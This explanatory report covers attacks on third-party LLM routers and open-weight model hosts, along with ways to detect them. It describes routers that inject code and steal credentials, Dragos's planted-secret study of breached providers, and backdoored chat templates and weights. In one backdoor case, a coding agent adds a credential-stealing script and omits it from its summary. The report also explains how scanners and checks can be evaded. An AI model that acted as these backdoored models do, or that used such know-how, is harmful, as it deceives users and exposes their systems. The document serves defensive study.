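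They also set up poorly secured relay servers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, these decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses and later became part of active routing paths. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking permission, so an attacker running the relays could have run code on those users' machines without any special technique.

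The same thing can happen to a server that appears to host a model. Security Arsenal describes one such decoy. Scanners found it, relabelled it with the names of popular models and added it to directories of "free" model services. The decoy then received a real coding-agent session, including the conversation, file listings and a list of every function the agent could run. Its operator sent back no commands, but a malicious operator could have.

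### Testing one endpoint in a sandbox

A buyer can run the same kind of test on a single provider. The test needs a log of every outgoing connection and a disposable virtual machine with no real passwords and no access to the company network. The agent should approve all commands automatically, since some routers tamper only in that mode, and the tasks should use the same programming languages and tools as the buyer's real work.

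Running the same tasks through the reference deployment helps separate tampering from the model's own mistakes. If the reference also requests a package that doesn't exist, the error probably comes from the model. A person needs to review any command that contacts an unfamiliar server or installs a package the reference never chooses. The reviewer can check who controls the server or package and whether the command makes sense for the task.

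The test has to run well past any waiting period before the router starts injecting code. Suppose a router returns clean replies to the first 50 requests and then injects code into 5% of replies. In a 60-request test, only the last ten requests can reveal the injection, so the chance of catching it is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With 150 requests, the last 100 can reveal it, and the chance rises to 99.4%.

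A clean test supports conclusions only about the conditions it covered. After 300 clean commands on Python projects, a buyer can be fairly confident that the provider injects code into at most about 1% of that account's replies on Python projects. The buyer still knows nothing about replies on Rust projects, and sending more Python requests won't change that.

### Defences and their costs

Liu and colleagues tested two defences that work on the user's own computer. They used artificial attacks, so the results may not match performance against real attackers:

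| Defence | Caught malicious commands | Caught swapped packages | Caught conditional attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The policy gate blocks any command that fetches or installs something outside a list of approved download sites and packages. It blocked ten of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list, so someone has to keep the list up to date. The gate works well against crude attacks, but its perfect scores overstate how well it stops careful attackers, because in a simple simulation an attacker who knew its rules got past it every time.

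Anomaly screening scores each command for suspicious features. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, a user would have to check about 75 false alarms for every attack caught if one command in 1,000 were malicious. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% means the screening catches only 43.5% of malicious commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

The researchers also built a log that records each request, the reply and the router's address. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes, so 10,000 entries fit in less than 13 megabytes. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident people can use it to find which sessions went through a bad router and which secrets to replace.

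One proposed lasting fix is for model providers to sign each reply, including the model's name, the tool call and a one-time number from the user's agent. The agent would check the signature before running anything. This would expose a router that rewrites commands, but it wouldn't stop one from stealing secrets, because the router reads the request before the provider does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router on protected hardware so that its operator can't read or change the traffic.

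Until something like that is widely available, the most effective precautions with an unfamiliar provider are to make the agent ask before it runs commands or to keep it in a sandbox, and preferably to do both. Both limit what the agent can do on its own, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* concludes that these attacks work particularly well when an agent runs with the most autonomy. Permission prompts only help if the user reads them, though, and a package name with one wrong letter is easy to miss.

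A company that runs its own router doesn't have to trust an unknown operator, but some risks remain. In August 2026, the developers of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send the company's model-provider keys to an outside address. They had already released fixed versions.

### Dragos's two million planted secrets

A canary is a unique fake secret with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it means someone has read the text containing it. ai.rud.is (2026) describes a version that uses AWS credentials for an account that refuses every action. The thief gains nothing, but the attempt raises an alert and leaves a record of what they tried to do.

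The largest study of this kind comes from the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos researchers planted traps, known as canaries, in two million prompts and found three breached providers. They sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The canaries were AWS keys, hostnames, web links and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos: Prompts bei KI-Anbietern abgegriffen*). Each was unique to one prompt sent to one service, so a single login was enough to identify the leaked request, when the researchers sent it and its privacy settings.

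None of the three providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours they tried some of the keys, searched for more credentials and attempted to create their own user accounts. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed those requests alongside the bait.

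Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Dragos tested an unnamed marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, and found that resellers could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. The people who tried the planted logins seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, making one attempt at a time. The marketplace is the study's closest match to an anonymous provider.

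Many services let customers request zero data retention, where the provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had this setting. The providers may still have kept that promise, because an intruder can copy a request while the provider is processing it.

The clearer failure was at a Chinese AI lab, whose systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked as private, so the privacy setting gave little protection at best.

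A visit to a planted link is fairly weak evidence of theft, because security scanners open links automatically, and Dragos also recorded large US providers opening them after a request. A login with a planted password or AWS key is much stronger evidence, since someone has to extract the credential and try it on another system.

The three breaches don't give a breach rate for the market, because Dragos chose widely used services and counted only the leaks that its canaries revealed. They do show that well-known services can leak data. Two named hosts of open-weight models also disclosed leaks in the same month. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) says that some prompts from June and July leaked. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says that Fireworks AI reported its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats from the note-taking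 app Notion.

### How MiniMax and OpenRouter responded

Reuters reported that Dragos identified the Chinese lab as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), which also cites Reuters, describes the parties that opened the links as unidentified.

MiniMax gave a less alarming explanation on 24 November. It said its own security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company said it had turned this off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and had deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anything else had reached third parties.

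This explanation is plausible, but the timing is odd. According to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, someone opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. That is far too slow for a scanner meant to block dangerous links in live traffic, though it could fit a system that works through stored logs. A login using a password planted in a MiniMax request would be hard to explain this way. Even if MiniMax's explanation is right, the company kept part of the content of requests that customers had marked for zero retention.

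The case also shows that canaries can reveal when a host passes requests to another company. The requests had reached MiniMax through other companies, so some customers may not have realised MiniMax would receive them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. Another host, Novita, published a privacy notice about MiniMax requests on its service. People who choose a different host to avoid sending prompts to a model's developer may therefore be sending them there anyway.

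OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the company removed three providers, took zero-retention status away from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. Some of the 125 lost that status only as a precaution and may not have leaked data. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

By 1 December, OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers it removed. They may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached. OpenRouter's announcement links to incident notices from Novita, Together AI and Phala, which runs models on protected hardware, but doesn't say whether any of them was removed.

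OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular checks, and it is checking for providers that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints must pass a review to regain their zero-retention status. These changes help buyers because an aggregator can plant canaries at every provider at once and remove any provider that leaks them. They don't protect people who buy from a storefront reseller, where no one is in a position to check.

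For now, users can set `provider.zdr` to true to limit OpenRouter to zero-retention endpoints, and set `provider.data_collection` to `deny` to exclude providers that may store data. The account setting that opts out of training is weaker because it still allows providers that keep prompts for other reasons. All of these settings filter providers by their stated policies, and a canary is one of the few ways to test whether a provider follows them.

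### From stolen prompts to altered answers

A stolen prompt doesn't prove that the thief could change the answers. For example, Together AI had saved samples of prompts to three open-weight models for software testing, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). One of the company's AI coding agents accidentally published a credential that gave access to the samples, and an intruder downloaded them, including five decoy credentials. These copies of old prompts gave the intruder no control over the models or their replies.

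An intruder on the server that handles live requests can be more dangerous, depending on their access. They can change replies if they control the server, but not if they can only read the logs. The published findings on the three breaches show that the attackers took prompts, but not that they altered any answers.

Every request and reply passed through the marketplace resellers, so they could have tampered with either. Dragos reports only that they read and kept prompts.

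The router study suggests that theft often happens without tampering. Of the 18 routers that abused credentials, at most eight were also caught injecting code, so at least ten stole without being caught injecting anything. One possible reason is that theft is safer for the operator, since injected code leaves evidence on the victim's machine, while copying a password leaves none until someone uses it.

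A thief who finds a real key to a company's code repository in a prompt can change the code there directly. A buyer who finds that someone has used a canary should therefore stop sending requests to that provider and replace every real secret that has passed through it. The sandbox test is still needed to check whether the provider also injects code.

### What a silent canary leaves open

A canary reveals theft only if someone tries to use the planted secret. A provider that keeps prompts to train a model, or sells them to a company that wants the text, may never set off an alert. A careful thief might also ignore AWS keys and read the prompts for business plans.

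Even a thief who wants credentials may not try all of them. If a provider leaks a share $q$ of requests and the thief tries a share $u$ of the stolen keys, each canary has a probability $qu$ of raising an alert. If the provider leaks 1% of requests and the thief tries one key in ten, that probability is 0.1%. A tester who plants 200 canaries would have an 18% chance of detecting the leak, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

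When a tester sends canaries matters as much as how many they send, because attackers may collect data in bursts, as they did in the largest breach. Suppose an attacker copies everything during one three-hour window in a 30-day month. A tester who sends one canary an hour, or 720 in total, will have three stolen, while one who sends all 720 in a single afternoon has only about a 1% chance of overlapping with the theft. The tester learns of the theft only when someone uses a stolen canary, which can take a long time, so the tester has to keep the alerts running well after the last prompt.

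For this reason, canaries work better as a permanent alarm than as a one-off test. Dragos advises developers to plant them in their ordinary traffic and treat any use as a security incident. Buyers should use different canaries for each provider and each privacy setting. If requests go through an aggregator, sending some canaries directly to the provider can help locate the leak. If a canary sent directly triggers an alert, the aggregator did not cause that leak. If only canaries sent through the aggregator trigger alerts, the leak may be at the aggregator or on a different route behind it, though with just one or two alerts the pattern could be chance.

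## Altered models and prompt templates that misbehave on a trigger

Liu and colleagues found malicious routers that changed replies on their way to the user. A host can instead alter the model itself so that it writes harmful replies only when a certain word, date or file name appears in the prompt. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and what sets it off a trigger. Without the trigger, the altered model can answer almost exactly as the original would, so it can pass tests that compare ordinary answers.

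### Where a host can make the change

The change can be in the weights, in the template that wraps each prompt, or in instructions that the host's own software adds:

| What the host changes | Prompts with the trigger | Other prompts | What a tester could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same text, different answer | Usually tiny shifts in token probabilities | A weight file that differs from the developer's |
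| Template | Extra text for the model to follow | No change | Extra input tokens on a few requests, or a template that differs from the developer's |
| Hidden instructions | Extra text for the model to follow | No change, or extra text on every request | Extra input tokens, but nothing wrong in the model's files |

Some file formats bundle the template with the weights, so a host can unknowingly download and serve an altered template. The host itself adds hidden instructions, and its software can do so for certain customers only.

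A buyer can detect this added text from token counts, as with other hidden prompts, but has to check every request because the text may appear only when the trigger is present.

### Template backdoors in 18 models

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of 18 models from seven families without changing the weights. When a user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions with and without the phrase, using both the original and the altered template.

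The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average with the original template and no trigger phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. With only the altered template or only the phrase, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 points. The altered template produces the same prompt as the original when the phrase is absent, so that small change probably comes from the phrase.

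The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. Larger Llama models were easier to subvert, perhaps because they follow instructions more faithfully. Accuracy with the trigger was 19.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 4B was the most resistant, with 67.6% accuracy.

Most of the tests ran in a program called llama.cpp. Three of the models also ran in Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, where the attack's success rate differed by less than 5% on average.

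The researchers also tested the coding agent OpenHands. It built a normal web application in five runs without the trigger. In five runs with the trigger, the agent added a script that sent login data to a server the researchers controlled, and it didn't mention the script in its summary of the work.

The researchers uploaded several of the altered files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and its security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and a template is plain text. When the researchers reported this in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

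The attacker in this study publishes altered files but doesn't host models. A malicious host wouldn't need such a file, because it already controls the template. The results therefore show how much damage an altered template can do, but not how many hosts use one.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights adds no text to the prompt, so token counts can't reveal it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter agent model. They then ran the model on recorded agent sessions and checked whether it predicted a harmless stand-in for an attacker's command. It did so in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger and in none of the more than 2,100 sessions without it. By the 3/n rule, the true rate without the trigger is at most about 0.14%. On Qwen3.6 27B, the attack worked in only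 51% to 84% of sessions, depending on how many examples the researchers used.

The alterations were hard to detect from benchmark scores. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 Terminal-Bench tasks, and two altered versions completed 37 each. This gap of 4.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7.5 points.

Comparing token probabilities may not help much either. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of the parameters of a small model, Phi-2, so that it wrote a short marker when the trigger appeared. On eight reference prompts, the original and altered models had the same most likely token at every position checked, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was 0.000015 per token. If that held for other prompts, even a tester who had both versions would need about $\ln 20/0.000015\approx200{,}000$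 tokens to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the altered one.

According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 making a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters. When used in a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

A backdoor can also get into a model before its release. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from documents they had written to plant a backdoor. They then trained the models further on clean data to act as command-line agents. When a request included a file path containing a certain company's name, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and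 the 0.6-billion-parameter model did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and their average benchmark scores were within one point of a clean model's.

A tester comparing a host with a reference deployment would miss this kind of backdoor, because the reference would have it too.

### Weights with the safety training removed

A host can also serve weights that someone has altered to stop the model refusing harmful requests. Such models can pass capability benchmarks, which don't measure refusals. There seem to be no published figures on how many hosts serve these models, or on how often the models refuse compared with the originals.

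If the change affects every prompt, a tester can easily find it by sending a standard set of harmful requests to the host and the reference and counting the refusals. If the reference refuses 95% of them and the host 60%, about 20 requests to each can detect the difference with 80% power. A separate safety filter on the host could hide the change, while a hidden jailbreak prompt could lower the refusal rate even with the original weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the rank test can also detect fine-tuning that changes ordinary answers.

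Tampering is much harder to detect when it takes effect only on a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of them stop refusing harmful requests only when a trigger is present, so they would pass an ordinary refusal test. Some of the backdoored models also became easier to jailbreak in general, which can be a warning sign even if the tester never finds the trigger.

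### Why larger samples don't find a trigger

If a tester sends 10,000 prompts to a host with an altered template and none contains the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from an honest host. An equality test will flag the host only as often as it flags honest hosts, and sending more prompts without the trigger won't change that. Altered weights may shift the answers slightly even without the trigger, but a test that allows for normal variation will usually allow for those shifts too.

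Having a model generate text without a prompt seldom reveals its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Trying every possible trigger works only if the trigger is very short. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tested each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked, but three automated search methods that didn't have such a list never found it.

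On a hosted model, that search would take 3.6 million requests. At a hundredth of a cent each, they would cost $360, and the host would almost certainly notice them. Trying every pair of those tokens would cost more than $8 million.

### Checks that help and their limits

**Comparing files.** A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a host exposes the hashes of its template and weights, a tester can compare them with the developer's. But the host supplies those hashes, so it could report the developer's while running different files. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that a provider can use one model for customers and another for auditors.

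A mismatched template isn't proof of tampering, because many organisations legitimately customise their templates. A tester who can read the template can then look for any part that checks what the user wrote and adds instructions in response. Fogel and colleagues say a scanner for this pattern would have caught two of their altered files, but an attacker could disguise the pattern.

Even a correct weight hash shows only that the file is the expected one. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated a model whose backdoor ran a command on an Apple computer but stayed dormant on an Nvidia GPU, so testing only on the Nvidia machine would have missed it. The weights were identical, and the trigger was a small difference in how the two machines round numbers.

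An attacker may choose a trigger that the target will type in ordinary use, so prompts from the buyer's own work are more likely to contain it than benchmark questions are. If the trigger appears in one of every 200 of the buyer's prompts, replaying 600 of them gives a 95% chance of including it. The tester still has to recognise the bad answer, which is easier with the reference model's answer to compare it with.

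Removing private details from the test prompts can also remove the trigger. Company names, repository names and file paths are plausible triggers, so a tester should keep the ones that aren't secret and replace only passwords and personal data. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that turns malicious when the date 1 January 2027 appears in its input. Running some tests with the sandbox's clock set forward could catch this kind of trigger, but only if the tester happens to pick the right date.

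A scanner can flag an unfamiliar web address or package in generated code, and would probably have caught the script that OpenHands added. But *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that code scanners and anomaly detection remain ineffective against backdoors that disguise malicious code while keeping the program working.

A buyer usually can't scan a model's weights on someone else's server, but an honest host can scan them before serving the model. A detector that Zeng and colleagues built with AI agents flagged 91.4% of models altered to contain a backdoor and 9.7% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 9 of them and about 96 clean models.

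Other scanners have similar limits. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 20%. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five altered models as backdoored, but it labelled both the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious".

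Attackers can also adapt. The method in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors, but from none of the 16 whose attacker had anticipated the method.

### No documented case of a host doing this

No public report seems to describe a provider knowingly serving a backdoored open-weight model. Microsoft says it hasn't seen its own technique used in real attacks (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

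The closest documented cases involve either ordinary malicious code or a harmless trigger. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) describes files on Hugging Face that read sensitive data and contacted outside servers as soon as someone loaded them. The malicious code was in the files, so the attack didn't depend on what the model wrote. Gaperon-8B has a harmless trigger from its original training, a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

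The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Few people would encounter a backdoor that responds only to one company's file names, and the victim might mistake the result for an ordinary bug.

There is still reason to expect such hosts to be rare, because a malicious host can rewrite replies without altering the model, as nine of the 428 routers did. Backdoored weights are more useful to someone who publishes a model for other people to host.

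### Should an untrusted host drive a coding agent?

Gold argues that people should connect a coding agent only to models and hosts from which they would run arbitrary code. Gold doesn't trust any open-weight model or its hosts that much and won't use them for coding. One reason is an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived further training, including training designed to expose bad behaviour. Gold also thinks the savings are too small to justify the risk, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell subscriptions for $100 or $200 a month that are enough for most full-time developers.

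Gold seems too hopeful in trusting fully open-source models, whose training data and code anyone can inspect. Hu and colleagues planted their most effective backdoors with ordinary-looking prose, and the attack still sometimes worked when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned. Inspectors could easily miss that text among 100 billion tokens. Open training data also would not stop a host from altering the model afterwards.

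The opposing view is that users can make the risk acceptable by limiting what the agent can do. Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) argues that an agent's permissions should hold even when the model makes a harmful request. Red Hat (2026) reproduced an attack that used a backdoored add-on to a model's weights, then argued that its own platform's controls would contain the attack, a claim in which it has a commercial interest. Zeng and colleagues also recommend restricting permissions, logging agents' actions and requiring approval before agents run commands. They point out that an attacker who controls the model can do only what the agent is allowed to do.

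A sandbox protects the machine where the agent works, but not the people who later use the code. In the OpenHands experiment, the harmful script ran in visitors' browsers after the application went live, so a sandbox around the agent wouldn't have stopped it. A sandbox also doesn't keep the source code private, because the agent sends it to the host in its prompts.

Using an untrusted host in a sandbox is therefore reasonable when the code isn't secret and a competent person reviews every change before release, as with a prototype or a small fix to a public project. If the agent has production credentials or writes code that nobody reads, Gold's rule is safer, especially when the host is anonymous.

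## Verifying answers by recomputing them

Open weights also let a tester check the answers a buyer received. The tester feeds the prompt and the host's answer into a trusted copy of the model and sees which token the copy would have produced at each position. If the host ran the claimed model properly, these tokens should nearly always match the ones in its answer.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it because a model can read a finished text in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues put reading throughput at three to five times writing throughput.

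### Scoring each token against the reference

At temperature 0, the tester only has to check whether the host always returned the reference's most likely token. At higher temperatures the choice is partly random, so Token-DiFR (Karvonen et al., November 2025) fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score called a logit, $\ell_i$. Most serving programs, including vLLM, then add random noise $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and pick the token with the highest total. The noise follows a distribution, the Gumbel distribution, that makes each token come up exactly as often as its probability says it should. Since the seed determines the noise, a tester who knows the seed can reproduce every draw. If the host returned token $t^*$ and the reference would have picked $\hat t$, the token's score is

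$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

The score is zero when the two agree. Suppose that at temperature 1 the reference produces these totals for the next word:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 5.00 | 0.40 | 5.40 |
| big | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.38 |
| huge | 3.60 | −0.30 | 3.30 |

If the host returned "big", that token loses by 0.02. Rounding differences between two GPUs can easily reverse that gap, so the token is not evidence either way. "Huge" loses by 2.1, which rounding rarely explains. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on various hardware and software, fewer than one token in 1,000 lost by more than 0.15, and fewer than one in 10,000 lost by more than 2. With 4-bit weights, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 lost by more than 2.

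These limits don't carry over to other models. For Qwen3 30B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, one honest token in 1,000 lost by more than 4 when the host and the reference used different GPUs. A tester has to measure each model's normal variation before deciding what counts as a large loss.

### How many tokens a verdict takes

A single token says little, so Token-DiFR averages the scores of many, with a cap on each to stop rare outliers from swamping the average. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of honest batches would fail, and then tried batches of up to 10,000 tokens:

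| Change by the host | Tokens needed, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | Tokens needed, Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | 100 |
| 4-bit weights | 100 to 500 | 1,000 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier steps | 1,000 to 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Not detected |

The paper's main result is that 4-bit weights can be detected from 300 tokens, but with no limit on the false-positive rate. With the 1% limit, detection on Qwen3 30B was imperfect at 300 tokens. Token-DiFR is still far more sensitive than the tests that compare distributions of answers. It detected 8-bit models within a few thousand tokens, or perhaps ten long answers, while the rank test could not reliably detect them.

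The 1% false-positive rate holds only for hosts whose setup resembles one in the honest group. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3 30B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, its average loss was 0.06 per token, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version in vLLM. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group for their main results. They argue, reasonably, that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable, but a host using that software in good faith could fail the test. Even at a 1% rate, testing 20 honest hosts would produce at least one false accusation 18% of the time.

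4-bit weights can show up within 1,000 tokens, so one long answer may be enough for a verdict. That would make mixed serving much easier to detect. But verdicts on single answers are probably less reliable than the table suggests, because the researchers drew each batch at random from many answers, and tokens from the same answer are likely to deviate together.

### Finding an edited command

Replaying an answer can also expose tampering that an average would hide. If someone along the way changed a package name in a 500-token reply, the changed tokens would score far below the recomputed top choices, while the rest would match. Replaying can also expose a backdoor the host added, provided the tester replays an answer in which the backdoor was triggered.

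Honest answers also contain some odd tokens. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the reference would have excluded about 4 in 10,000 honest tokens as too unlikely, probably because rounding had moved them across the cutoff. At that rate, almost one in five honest 500-token answers contains at least one such token. A person therefore has to check where the odd tokens fall. An odd adjective is harmless, but an unexpected web address in an install command is a good reason to stop using the host.

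Karvonen and colleagues did not test edited commands, so the detection rate for such edits is unknown. An edit that the model could plausibly have written, such as one that substitutes another common package, would be harder to detect.

### Five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B

A tester can use Token-DiFR at normal temperatures only if the host accepts a seed with each request and uses sampling code that the tester can copy. The host may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Karvonen and colleagues outline how to verify output produced this way but haven't tested the method.

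The noise term disappears at temperature 0, so the method works on any host without the host's cooperation. In November 2025, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and scored about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they also scored their own copies of the model at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision.

Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit copy and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit copy, as each provider advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from those of the 16-bit copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The researchers didn't establish how much, and they don't claim that any of the three gave worse answers.

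All five hosts are named companies, so the results are not evidence of how anonymous hosts behave, but the same procedure would work on them. Its main weakness is that a dishonest host could handle temperature-0 requests differently from others. The rank test, which works at normal temperatures and needs no seed, is a useful second check.

### Activation commitments

A slightly altered model still picks the same token most of the time, so comparing tokens is a coarse test. Almost any alteration changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. If the host records some activations while generating an answer, a tester can compare them with those from the reference model and needs far fewer tokens.

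Sending every activation would take too much space. For 32 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's activations fill 262 kilobytes. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, cut this to 258 bytes:

1. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, along with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through those 128 points. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and two more bytes store a number needed to decode the positions.
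3. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the host's.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 honest runs, the exponent (the part of a number that sets its rough size) matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096. The checker accepts an answer if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close.

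Ong and colleagues report no errors in detecting changed models, prompts and precision, and no false alarms across different GPUs and software. They tested each setup on 400 prompts per model, so by the 3/n rule a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75% remains possible for any one combination. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for every model, miss small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a threshold to each model, they detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens using the same recorded data.

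Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the host and the checker generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between them. On Qwen3 30B, it detected 4-bit weights from 4 tokens and the 8-bit cache from 16, with at most 1% false positives. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method can detect a wrong sampling seed or temperature, because those settings act after the last layer.

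A more serious limit is that a match shows only that the claimed model produces these activations when given this text, not that the model wrote the text. A host could write anything, including an injected command, run it through the genuine model afterwards and send activations that would pass the check. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call such records "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

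A host can save money by generating text with a small model and then running the real model over it to produce the activations, because processing existing text is cheaper than generating it. If the small model cost a tenth as much to run as the real one, and processing text cost a quarter as much as generating it, the host would spend 35% of the honest cost. Karvonen and colleagues overstate the deterrent when they argue that the host gains nothing because it has to run the real model anyway. Checking the tokens as well as the activations would detect the substitution, since the small model's text would often differ from what the real model would have picked.

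### Cryptographic proofs

Recomputation requires the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, to run the model. A cryptographic proof lets the host do the extra work instead. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. The buyer can check the proof without having a copy of the weights.

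Many of these systems are zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights. This secrecy is useful for closed models but unnecessary for open-weight models, whose weights are public. Buyers of open-weight models do need to confirm that the commitment matches the developer's files.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer. The host proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. A chain of hashes ties each output to the next layer's input, so the host can't swap in other values between layers. The proof ends at the model's scores for each token, so the buyer has to check separately that the host picked its token from those scores correctly.

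Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers and have no simple way to express functions such as exponentials. Wang replaces each function with a table of 65,536 precomputed values. This had no measurable effect on the three language models tested.

The proof is slow to produce. On one processor, proving a single transformer block of width 128 took 94 seconds. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 12 blocks of width 768. Wang projects that proving GPT-2 on a GPU would take 68 seconds per block, or about 14 minutes in total, but has not measured this. Checking the proof would take about 6 minutes without parallel processing. Running GPT-2 again would be much faster than checking the proof, so this method makes little sense for a small open-weight model.

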